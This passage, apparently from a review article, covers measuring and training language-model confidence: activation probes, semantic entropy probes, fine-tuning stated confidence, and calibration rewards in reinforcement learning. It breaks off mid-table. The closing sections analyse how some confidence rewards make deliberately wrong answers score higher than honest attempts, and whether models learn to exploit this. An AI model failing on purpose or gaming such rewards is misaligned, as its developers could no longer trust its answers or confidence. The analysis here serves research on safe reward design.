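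Another option is to average the activations over the whole response. In a 200-token reply with a two-token answer, the answer contributes only 1% of the average. Orgad and colleagues warn that averaging can therefore miss crucial details. Less information may be lost than the 1% figure suggests, because activations at later tokens can carry information about earlier ones. An average is easy to compute even when a reply makes many claims and has no single answer token, but it gives the whole reply one score, so it can't identify which claims are false.

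Probing can work on long replies. Han, Band and colleagues, in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, report that probes on one long response performed about as well as methods that need many sampled responses.

Reading activations later generally improves calibration too. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes fitted to activations from after the model had written its solution had lower calibration error in most layers than probes fitted to activations from before it. The best probes also beat the model's stated confidence in all three subject areas tested.

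### The early studies

Azaria and Mitchell started by compiling 6,084 true and false sentences for the models to read, on six topics including cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained a small neural network as a probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, its average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B, where guessing would give 50%. Prompting OPT-6.7B with worked examples gave only 54%. The probe results are slightly inflated because the researchers used the test topics to choose the best layer. *LUMOS* (2026) still uses their method but selects the layer on separate data.

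The probe was less accurate on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B had written itself. It labelled about 70% of them true, although only 48.6% were, and its accuracy ranged from 56% to 64% depending on the layer. Azaria and Mitchell then used some of these sentences to choose a new cut-off, which averaged 0.88 at the best layer and raised accuracy to 71%. A score near 0.88 was therefore borderline, even though it looked like strong evidence of truth, which is why a probe needs a calibration check on the kind of text it will judge. GPT-4 got 84.4% right when asked about the same sentences, so asking a stronger model can work better than probing a weak one.

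Orgad and colleagues examined which kinds of error can be detected from a model's internal activations. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to recognise different patterns of answers. The probes were good at identifying questions that drew many different answers, with AUROCs from 0.84 to 0.90 across four models. They were much less good at identifying questions on which the model kept repeating the same wrong answer, with AUROCs from 0.59 to 0.67. This limits the case for probes. Checking whether a model's answers agree misses repeated errors, so a probe would ideally catch them.

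The researchers also had their correctness probe choose among the 30 answers, which raised accuracy on all three tasks they tried. Accuracy sometimes rose by 30 to 40 points on questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer, but it rose very little where the model was already mostly right. A probe can therefore use the activations to identify a correct answer that the model seldom writes.

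### Probes that don't need an answer key

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes to predict how much a model's answers vary. They sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. If a share p_k of the answers falls into group k, the semantic entropy is:

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

If all ten answers agree, H is 0. If nine name Idaho and one names Texas, H is 0.33, and if the answers split evenly among five states, it is 1.61. The researchers divided the questions into high and low entropy and trained a logistic regression probe to predict which group a question belongs to from the activations. Training requires sampling, but no one has to grade the answers. Once trained, the probe needs only one response, or only the prompt if it reads the last prompt token.

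The probes predicted whether entropy was high or low with AUROCs between about 0.7 and 0.95. When the researchers gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training data had no such passages.

Semantic entropy probes detected wrong answers on familiar tasks about as well as probes trained on graded answers, with average AUROC differences of three points or less. They did better than those probes on new tasks, but sampling ten answers worked better still. A semantic entropy probe is likely to miss an error that the model repeats every time, because it is trained to predict low uncertainty when the model's answers agree.

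### Comparing probes with other methods

*Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) compared five kinds of confidence estimate on eight models from the Falcon and Mistral families. The two tasks were to separate true statements from false ones and to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. The paper scored each method by the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures ranking but isn't on the same scale as AUROC, because its chance level equals the share of positive cases.

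Trained probes were the most reliable on both tasks. On statements, they beat the other methods by at least 0.1 in nearly every case, although stated confidence came close in one instruction-tuned Mistral model. On questions, most of the other methods barely beat chance or did worse.

Mahaut and colleagues acknowledge that training gives the probe an advantage. It learned from about 54,000 labelled statements or 11,000 graded questions, while the other methods had no training data. Some of the other methods were also tested in weak forms. For questions, the token-probability method measured only how probable the question's wording was, and the model had to state its confidence before answering. The comparison supports using a probe when labels are available, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the activations and how much from the labels. The researchers expected prompting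 to catch up somewhat as models improved.

### Correct answers the model never writes

A probe that detects wrong answers may be detecting only the model's uncertainty, not any information about the right answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether activations favour correct answers over wrong ones to the same question. They used about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, and sampled 1,000 answers to each from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Another model graded the answers, and the researchers added the dataset's correct answer if it hadn't been sampled.

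They defined a model's knowledge of a fact, under a given scoring method, as:

K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs)

The researchers trained their probe on around 2,000 separate questions, most of which the model could answer. They compared it with the answer's token probability, the length-adjusted version of that probability, and P(True). They left out stated confidence because it had done so poorly in early tests.

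The probe had the highest K for all three models on all four kinds of question. Its average relative advantage over the best rival was 40%, equivalent to a rise from 50% to 70% of pairs. The advantage was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, where P(True) did well. Better use of token probabilities might narrow the gap. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that token probabilities did almost as well as a probe on logic problems.

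One of the questions was who makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. P(True) gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, 0.98. The probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all four incorrect ones, so K was 1. Its scores were 0.465 for "Volvo Buses", 0.080 for "Volvo" and 0.065 for "BMW Group". One question can't show that a probe is miscalibrated, but anyone who took 0.080 as the chance that "Volvo" was right would have rejected a correct answer. K measures how well the scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones, so a high K doesn't guarantee that the scores are usable as probabilities.

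On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it. This is the best evidence here that activations contain knowledge missing from the text, but that knowledge is hard to use. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the missing correct answers to the list raised it to 32.0%, but in practice nobody would know which answers to add.

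### What a probe requires

Probing requires access to the model's weights, or at least its activations. Developers have this for their own models and anyone can get it for open-weight ones, but people who use a closed model through a website or a paid interface usually can't get it. Each model also needs its own probe, because the same position in the activation vector can mean different things in different models.

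A correctness probe also needs graded answers. These are easy to get for code with automatic tests, hard to get for questions that only specialists can judge, and unavailable for questions that nobody can yet answer. Correctness probes often transfer poorly to new tasks, so a new subject may require more grading.

A probe's score is also separate from the model's reply. A model can write "The answer is certainly Texas" while a probe gives that answer a 30% chance of being correct. The user sees only the confident sentence unless the software displays the score or acts on it.

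### Whether the number is the model's own uncertainty

The model never states the probe's number. People help create it by supplying the grades, which the fitting procedure uses to find the activation patterns that went with errors. Similarly, a thermometer reading is a fact about a patient's body, not the patient's opinion, and the patient may not feel feverish.

Villuri and colleagues say a model knows something to the degree that a linear classifier can predict it from the model's activations, and expresses it to the degree that the model's answer reveals it. Under this definition, a probe can measure what a model knows, but the model doesn't have to use the information for it to count as known.

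Under a stricter definition, the signal would also have to affect what the model does. There is some evidence that stated confidence does this. *Not One Belief* (2026), reviewing work by Kumaran, reports that activations recorded after an answer in Gemma models predicted whether the model would later give that answer or withhold it. Steering the activations along a direction specific to stated confidence changed how often the model withheld answers. Across several models, stated confidence predicted these decisions better than it predicted correctness, while calibrated token probabilities tracked correctness. The signal that guides a model's behaviour may therefore differ from the one that best predicts its errors, which is the one a correctness probe is meant to detect.

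A semantic entropy probe has a better claim to measure the model's own uncertainty than a correctness probe does, because it is trained to predict how much the model's own answers vary. A correctness probe is closer to an outside forecast of whether an answer is right, made using the model's internal activations. Its scores can also change with wording, which is a reason not to treat them as a settled degree of belief. When Mahaut and colleagues reworded true and false statements without changing their meaning, the probe's scores barely moved for many facts but varied widely for others, with standard deviations of up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

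In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) tested whether a model could benefit from what a probe detects. They had Qwen3 models pause while solving maths problems and write a question about what was unclear. A probe read the activations before and after this question and predicted how often the solution would be correct. Its Brier score was 0.157 for the smallest model and 0.121 for the largest. These scores are hard to judge without knowing how often the models succeeded, since always predicting 85% on problems with an 85% success rate would score 0.128.

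When the probe's score was low, a second model, usually a copy of the first, answered the question, and the first model rewrote the doubtful step. These interventions were as likely to break a correct solution as to fix a wrong one. Luo and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't necessarily use the signal in its activations to assess its own work. The failed repairs are weaker evidence for this than they may seem, because a model could detect a wrong step and still be unable to fix it.

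## The case for teaching confidence with graded examples

Unlike probing, fine-tuning changes the confidence a model reports. It trains the model on many of its own answers, each paired with the confidence it should have stated.

A model pretrained to predict text learns to write "I'm 90% sure" where people would write it. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* that such training can at best faithfully copy the people who wrote the text, and most people are badly calibrated on unfamiliar subjects. Copying well-calibrated experts wouldn't solve the problem either, because a model's strengths differ from theirs. Lin and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which beat most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse than them at questions like 2 × 3 × 7. A person's confidence would be too low for GPT-3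 on the quiz and too high on the multiplication.

The training text contains no record of how often a new model is right, because people wrote it before the model existed. The model can't work this out alone either. *Position* (2026) notes that the correctness labels have to come from an external source of truth. On this argument, someone has to grade the model's answers and show it the results.

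The model may start with a useful internal signal. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), reinforcement learning cut a model's ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, apparently by improving how the model turned an existing signal into words. If that is right, graded examples mostly teach the model which percentage goes with which internal state, which would help explain why a few thousand examples or fewer can be enough.

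### Three kinds of target

Each training example needs a target, the confidence that the model should learn to state. Suppose a researcher samples ten answers to the rodeo question, and the model writes "Texas" six times, "Idaho" three times and "Wyoming" once. The main kinds of target would be:

| Target | For "Idaho" | For "Texas" | What the model has to learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | 100% | 0% | Whether this answer is right |
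| Success rate | 30% | 30% | How often its answers to such questions are right |
| Agreement | 30% | 60% | How often its samples give this answer |

Correctness targets separate right answers from wrong ones, but a single outcome is a noisy guide to probability, since an answer with a 30% chance of being right still gets a target of 0% or 100%. Success rates are smoother, but they give every answer to a question the same target. Agreement is easy to measure because it needs no answer key, but here it would teach the model to report 60% confidence in an error, which would be honest but inaccurate. Some researchers have used token probabilities as targets instead.

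### The early experiments

Lin and colleagues used GPT-3's success rates as its confidence targets. They wrote 21 kinds of arithmetic problem and divided them by number of digits and format, so that some groups were easy for GPT-3 and others nearly impossible. For each group in the training set, which was mostly addition and subtraction, they graded 100 of GPT-3's answers and used the group's success rate as the target for all 100. This produced about 10,000 examples. The researchers acknowledge that the method is crude. It could assign low confidence to "10 × 10 = 100" because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong.

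They then tested the model on two other sets of problems. One had questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208", and the other had multiplication and division. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Source of confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence, fine-tuned | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Token probability of the answer, no training | 0.374 | 0.104 |
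| Probability of the token "True", fine-tuned | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| One fixed number for every answer | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Stated confidence did best on questions with several right answers, where token probabilities are at a disadvantage because the model has to split its probability between the valid answers. On multiplication and division, stated confidence was no better than giving every answer the same confidence. The experiment showed that a model could learn to state useful confidence in words, but not that this was always the best way to get a useful confidence estimate.

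GPT-3 did almost as well without fine-tuning when the prompt contained 50 labelled examples, which supports the idea that it already had a relevant signal. In one version, the model learned to give one of five labels instead of a percentage, and meaningless names such as "john" and "sam" worked slightly better than labels running from "lowest" to "highest". The model evidently learned what each label stood for from the examples.

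Kapoor and colleagues moved on to general questions and open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They collected about 20,000 graded answers from 16 question sets and tested the trained models on exam questions in 57 subjects, with and without answer options. Their method is closest to a trained version of P(True), so the model's confidence is a token probability rather than a percentage it writes.

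Training on about 1,000 graded examples was enough to beat prompting and sampling, and worked nearly as well as training on the full 20,000. More examples continued to help, but the gains shrank after about 5,000.

Kapoor and colleagues also compared a probe on frozen activations with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The probe beat the untrained methods on multiple-choice questions, but good results on open-ended questions required changing the model. The probe read only the final layer, so a probe on an earlier layer might have narrowed the gap. Fine-tuning also needed a penalty for drifting away from the original model's predictions. Without it, average ECE rose from 0.108 to 0.299.

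One experiment tested what the training taught by replacing the answers in the training data with wrong ones while keeping the original grades. A model trained on these examples could learn which questions tend to cause errors, but not how to judge an answer. It did about as well as the probe and much worse than a model trained normally. The skill therefore involves both spotting hard questions and judging the answer itself.

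Neither part requires self-knowledge. After training, Mistral 7B ranked Llama 2 7B's answers better than Llama 2 7B did. This is awkward for anyone who wants a model to report its own internal state, but it is useful in practice because people can train an open model to judge a closed model's answers.

### How ConfTuner works

Estimating a success rate for each question requires grading several sampled answers. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training on one answer per question, graded for correctness.

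Fine-tuning a model on examples with "100%" written after right answers and "0%" after wrong ones doesn't teach it to state intermediate confidence, such as "70%". The standard loss rewards the model for matching how often each token appears, so if a certain kind of answer is right 70% of the time, the model learns to write "100%" with probability 0.7 and "0%" with probability 0.3. If the software always picks the most probable token, the user sees "100%" every time.

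ConfTuner uses a different loss:

1. The model answers a question and writes "Confidence:".
2. The training program reads the model's raw scores for the tokens 0 to 100 and turns them into probabilities q₀ to q₁₀₀ that sum to 1. It ignores all other tokens.
3. A grader marks the answer y = 1 if it is right and y = 0 if it is wrong.
4. The program computes the loss below, with N = 100, and adjusts the model to reduce it.

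Loss = Σ qᵢ (y − i/N)²

This is the Brier score the model would get on average if it picked its confidence at random using the probabilities q. A small example shows where it leads. Suppose there are only five levels of confidence, and the answers to a certain kind of question are right 70% of the time:

| Confidence level | Loss if right | Loss if wrong | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
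| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.4125 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.2125 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

An overconfident model might write 100% with probability 0.7, 75% with probability 0.2 and 50% with probability 0.1. Its average loss is 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.2125 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.2775. For any such mixture, the average loss is a weighted average of the numbers in the last column, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. The model does best by always writing 75%, the level closest to the true 70%.

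The general proof takes the same two steps. If the true chance of being right is η, the average loss for a confidence level p is:

η(1 − p)² + (1 − η)p² = (p − η)² + η(1 − η)

The last term doesn't depend on p, so the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the level nearest to η. The loss is therefore proper in the sense that the model does best by giving the most accurate number available.

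The proof describes the best possible outcome, which training may not reach. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) analyse an average Brier reward of the same form, used in reinforcement learning. They prove that the training signal on each confidence level is proportional to the probability the model already gives that level. The same algebra applies to ConfTuner's loss, so a model that almost never writes "30%" will be slow to learn when it should.

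Li and colleagues trained three models on questions that need several steps of reasoning, then tested them on new questions of that kind and on four other sets. These are the averages over all five:

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

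ConfTuner had a lower average ECE and a higher average AUROC than two earlier training methods on all three models. It needed only 2,000 graded answers and four minutes of training on four graphics processors, while one of the earlier methods sampled 100 answers per question.

Calibration improved a lot, but average AUROC stayed below 0.7 and Qwen remained badly overconfident. Training also changed the answers somewhat. Llama's accuracy on yes/no questions that require reasoning fell from 71.1% to 66.8%. Accuracy hardly changed on some other question sets, and Ministral's rose on questions about common misconceptions.

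Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the frozen Llama model's final layer. The best version of the classifier had an average AUROC of 0.656 and an ECE of 0.131, close to ConfTuner's 0.674 and 0.108. Changing the whole model helped, as Kapoor and colleagues had found, but the gain was small. The trained Llama model could also judge GPT-4o's answers slightly better than GPT-4o did, with an AUROC of 0.628 against 0.595.

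### Which target works best

Wang and colleagues propose a target halfway between success rate and correctness. For the rodeo question, "Idaho" would get (30% + 100%)/2 = 65%, and each wrong answer would get (30% + 0%)/2 = 15%. These targets average 30% over the ten samples, the same as the success rate, so they separate right answers from wrong ones without making the model more or less confident overall.

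To compare targets, they trained Qwen3-8B on 5,400 answers to 2,700 maths questions, using the standard loss on the confidence tokens. The averages over eight sets of maths problems were:

| Target | AUROC | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 0.681 | 0.325 |
| Success rate only | 0.733 | 0.199 |
| Half and half | 0.797 | 0.177 |
| Agreement | 0.577 | 0.394 |

Targets based on correctness alone did poorly, as one would expect without a loss like ConfTuner's. The mixture did best, although the training data did not meet the conditions of the averaging argument. Each question contributed one right and one wrong answer, whatever its success rate. A question that the model gets right 10% of the time would therefore have targets of 55% and 5%, which average 30% rather than 10%.

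The agreement result is weak evidence about how well agreement works as a target. Wang and colleagues followed an earlier recipe and trained this version only on correct answers, which left it with half as many examples and half as many training steps.

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) got much better results with agreement in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They first measured how accurate answers were at each level of agreement, then used that accuracy as the target. For example, if answers with 60% agreement were right 45% of the time, the target would be 45%. This method again requires an answer key, but it corrects the overconfidence that raw agreement would teach.

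With this method, GPT-4.1 mini's ECE on grade-school maths fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76, while its accuracy barely changed. An overconfident model can have an ECE of 0.75 only if it gets at most a quarter of the problems right, so much of the improvement in ECE could have come from learning that these problems were hard for it. The rise in AUROC shows that it also got better at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones.

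### A failed attempt and its repair

A model can't learn when to be unsure if nearly all its examples show high confidence. Cacioli (2026) encountered this problem in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, a pre-registered study, with its plan and success criteria filed in advance. The aim was to train Gemma 3 4B to state in one response the confidence that would otherwise take ten samples to measure. Before training, the model gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions, and its AUROC was 0.554.

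Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and set the target confidence by how many were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. This target is a success rate because it counts correct answers rather than matching ones, though he calls it self-consistency. Each training example paired the model's most common answer with the target.

To avoid teaching the model false answers, the plan kept only the questions for which the model's most common answer was correct. This removed 893 questions, including all 729 that the model had got wrong ten times out of ten. Of the 1,107 that remained, 963 had a target of 95%. The model could fit this data well by always writing 95%, and it almost always did. AUROC fell to 0.509, accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the plan's rules required Cacioli to stop.

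Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774. The model now almost always gave one of two confidence levels. It wrote 5% on 494 questions, of which it got 22.3% right, and 95% on 498, of which it got 77.1% right. These confidence levels are too extreme, but a user could relabel them as 22% and 77%. Cacioli presents the result as exploratory because he thought of the fix after seeing the failure.

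A control experiment makes the result more convincing. Cacioli trained another copy on the same questions and answers but shuffled the targets among them. This copy fitted its training data equally well, but its AUROC on new questions was 0.501, which is about chance. So practice at writing percentages was not enough, and the model had to see the right target with each question.

The repaired model's accuracy was still only 49.7%. The false answers in its training data probably weren't the main cause, because the filtered version had lost just as much accuracy without them. Stated confidence also still scored below the probes, which reached 0.805 at the final layer and 0.837 at a middle one. Cacioli compares the repaired model with an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten samples, but nobody could get that score in practice, because counting the correct samples requires an answer key.

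Wang and colleagues train the model's confidence on every example, but train its reasoning and answers only on the correct ones. This lets them keep wrong answers in the training data without teaching the model to write them.

### Self-checking as a side effect

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, went further and trained only the confidence. Llama 3.2 3B worked through a grade-school maths problem, gave its answer and, when asked, said how confident it was. The target was the success rate over ten samples, and the loss covered only the tokens that expressed the confidence. The training examples didn't show the model how to check its work, and the loss didn't reward it for checking.

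On new problems, AUROC rose from 0.506 to 0.813 and ECE fell from 0.207 to 0.057. The share of responses with self-checks, such as "let me double-check", rose from under 1.5% to about 20%. Average response length grew from 227 to 289 tokens, and accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.3%. Self-checks were most common where confidence was low. Responses in the lowest-confidence group were almost five times as long as the model's average before this training.

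Training a model to state its confidence can change how it reasons, because it uses the same weights for both. Jang and colleagues interpret the checks as a response to uncertainty. Hard problems might separately cause long working and low confidence, but that wouldn't explain why responses became longer overall.

When the researchers assigned the confidence targets at random, accuracy was 2.1 points lower and responses were 49 tokens shorter than with the real targets, so accuracy and length were both close to the untrained model's. As with Gemma, the effect depended on matching the targets to the questions. However, the experiment doesn't show that the checks caused the rise in accuracy, and some low-confidence responses got stuck in long, repetitive loops.

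## Rewarding calibrated confidence in reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model's confidence on a fixed set of examples. Developers usually also train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own attempts at problems. Scoring only whether the answer is right tends to leave models overconfident or make them more so. Several research groups have therefore made the score depend on the model's stated confidence too. The choice of formula matters because some formulas give a deliberately wrong answer a higher score than the model's best attempt.

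### Why rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing

The standard reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right gets an average reward of p, and "I don't know" gets 0. Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever p is above zero, even for a random guess at a stranger's birthday, which has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

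*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that declining to answer is never the best response on a test that marks every response right or wrong and gives no credit for declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper work this way. Developers use such benchmarks to choose between models and training methods, so their choices can favour guessing even if the training reward does not.

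The same researchers give an example in a follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). On a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. The researchers also tried a simple safeguard on four leading models, in which each model answered twice and withheld its answer if the two versions disagreed. This reduced wrong answers but also removed some right ones, so the safer models would have scored lower on a leaderboard based on accuracy. The researchers propose stating in each question the penalty for a wrong answer, as in the answer-or-pass prompts described earlier.

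A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one doesn't depend on stated confidence. A wrong answer gets the same reward whether the model states 99% confidence or 20%, so the reward does nothing to correct overconfidence. The reward affects token probabilities more directly. Suppose a model meets many questions that it can't tell apart, and the answer is A for 60% of them and B for the rest. Supervised training on the correct answers moves the probability of A towards 60%, because its objective favours matching the frequencies in the data. In reinforcement learning, the model does best by always answering A, which is right 60% of the time. If it instead chose A at random 60% of the time and B otherwise, it would be right only 52% of the time. The model therefore ends up giving nearly 100% probability to an answer that is right 60% of the time.

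Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) make a general version of this argument in *Know When You're Wrong*. To test it, they used different methods to train copies of Qwen3-4B on the same data from seven tasks. They measured confidence by the token probability of the answer label, or of "Yes" when they asked the model if its answer was correct.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the released model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
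| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |

Supervised training did much better, but the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning made calibration worse. ECE fell slightly, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the rise in accuracy, and AUROC barely changed. The released model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so there was no model without it for comparison.

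Other experiments come closer to a before-and-after test. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths with a correctness-only reward, and its average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They measured overconfidence with a version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. Calculated from token probabilities, this measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362 across five sets of problems, even though accuracy improved. For the model's stated confidence, ECE fell from 0.435 to 0.372 as accuracy rose, but AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.532, close to chance.

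Rising accuracy makes all these ECE figures hard to interpret. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with a correctness-only reward on questions that require combining facts from several passages, then tested it on six other question sets. Accuracy on those sets barely changed, from 53.3% before training to 53.9% after, while the ECE of stated confidence rose from 0.40 to 0.46. This is better evidence that the training itself increased overconfidence.

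### The RLCR reward

Damani and colleagues proposed a small change to the reward, which they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model reasons about the question, gives an answer, analyses its own uncertainty and writes a confidence q between 0 and 1. With z = 1 for a correct answer and z = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

Reward = z − (q − z)²

The first term rewards correctness, and the second subtracts the squared error in the confidence, q. The total reward is therefore 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, these rewards are 0.99 and −0.81. At 10% confidence, they are 0.19 and −0.01.

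If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is:

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last form shows both properties that Damani and colleagues prove. Only the second term depends on q, and it reaches its maximum of zero when q = p, so honest confidence is optimal. The expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model also maximizes its reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

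If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, a model that states a confidence of 0.7 earns an average reward of 0.49. It would earn 0.40 by stating 1 and 0.45 by stating 0.5. Writing nonsense with zero confidence avoids all calibration error but earns exactly 0, less than any honest attempt with some chance of success.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on 20,000 questions. Each question came with eight passages, and the researchers had removed one or both of the passages needed to answer two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. On new questions of the same kind, the results were:

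| Training reward | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |

Calibration became nearly perfect, while accuracy fell by about one point. RLCR was also slightly better calibrated than a probe and separately trained classifiers. Ranking improved less than calibration did. In a second experiment, on maths, ECE was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the correctness-only reward.

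RLCR also made the model's confidence more consistent. Its confidence varied less across different chains of reasoning that led to the same answer, and it less often gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

### How a confidence reward can favour wrong answers

Other proper scoring rules also make honest confidence optimal, so it might seem that any of them could replace the squared error. The logarithmic score, the usual loss for training classifiers, shows why this isn't true. If it replaces the squared error, a correct answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). With honest confidence, the expected reward is:

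p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.3, the expected reward is 0.3 − 0.361 − 0.250, or about −0.31. A deliberately wrong answer with near-zero confidence gets a reward of almost 0, so it scores higher than the model's best attempt.

The squared error causes the same problem if it counts for too much. With the second term doubled, the honest expected reward is p − 2p(1 − p), which is −0.12 at p = 0.3. These are the best expected rewards for an honest attempt at different chances of success:

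| Chance of being right | RLCR | Doubled squared error | Logarithmic score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 in every row. Failing on purpose therefore has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt when the chance of success is below 50% with the doubled error, or below about 65% with the logarithmic score. This never happens with RLCR. If the squared-error term has weight k and the chance of success is p, an honest attempt has an expected reward of p − kp(1 − p). This stays above zero for every p above zero only if k is at most 1, so RLCR's weight of 1 is the largest that never favors deliberate failure.

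If responses like "Unknown" with 0% confidence score 0 while real attempts average −0.31, reinforcement learning will make such responses more common, even if the model doesn't plan this.

### Conditions for a safe reward

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards avoid this problem. They write f(c) for the reward for a correct answer with confidence c and g(c) for the reward for a wrong one. They require that:

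1. f never falls and g never rises as c increases.
2. The expected reward is highest when stated confidence equals the true chance of success.
3. The best expected reward never falls as the chance of success rises.

They prove that a reward meets these requirements exactly when some function w(c), which is never negative, satisfies:

Slope of f(c) = (1 − c) × w(c)

Slope of g(c) = −c × w(c)

f(0) ≥ g(0)

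Here f(0) and g(0) are the rewards as confidence approaches zero. If w is always positive, honest confidence is the only optimal choice.

The proof starts from the expected reward, p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c). The two slope conditions make its slope in c equal to (p − c) × w(c), so the expected reward rises until c reaches p and then falls, which makes honest confidence optimal. With honest confidence, the expected reward changes with p at a rate of f(p) − g(p), the extra reward for being right. This difference grows with confidence because f rises while g falls. If it isn't negative at zero confidence, it is never negative, and improving an answer never lowers the expected reward.

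Any proper scoring rule can therefore be checked by comparing rewards at near-zero confidence, where a correct answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR passes because both rewards are 0. The doubled squared error fails because a correct answer at zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. The logarithmic score also fails, since the reward for a correct answer falls without limit as confidence approaches zero. It passes if it is multiplied by about 0.19 and confidence is restricted to between roughly 0.5% and 99.5%.

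Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards with penalties for guessing. A question can be treated as appearing in many answer-or-pass quizzes at once, each with its own threshold t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Stating a confidence of 70% then means answering in every quiz with a threshold below 70% and passing in the others. If the quiz with threshold t has weight 2(1 − t), the points for a stated confidence c add up to 1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one. These totals equal the RLCR reward, so RLCR and the error penalties recommended by Kalai and colleagues create the same incentive.

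### Whether models exploit unsafe rewards

A loophole in a formula matters little if models don't learn to exploit it during training. To test whether they do, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with safe and unsafe rewards on several datasets, split by difficulty. Some of their results are below. The reading questions had two source passages removed at random.

| Reward | Reading, easy | Reading, medium | Reading, hard | Advanced maths, easy | General maths, hard |
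| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
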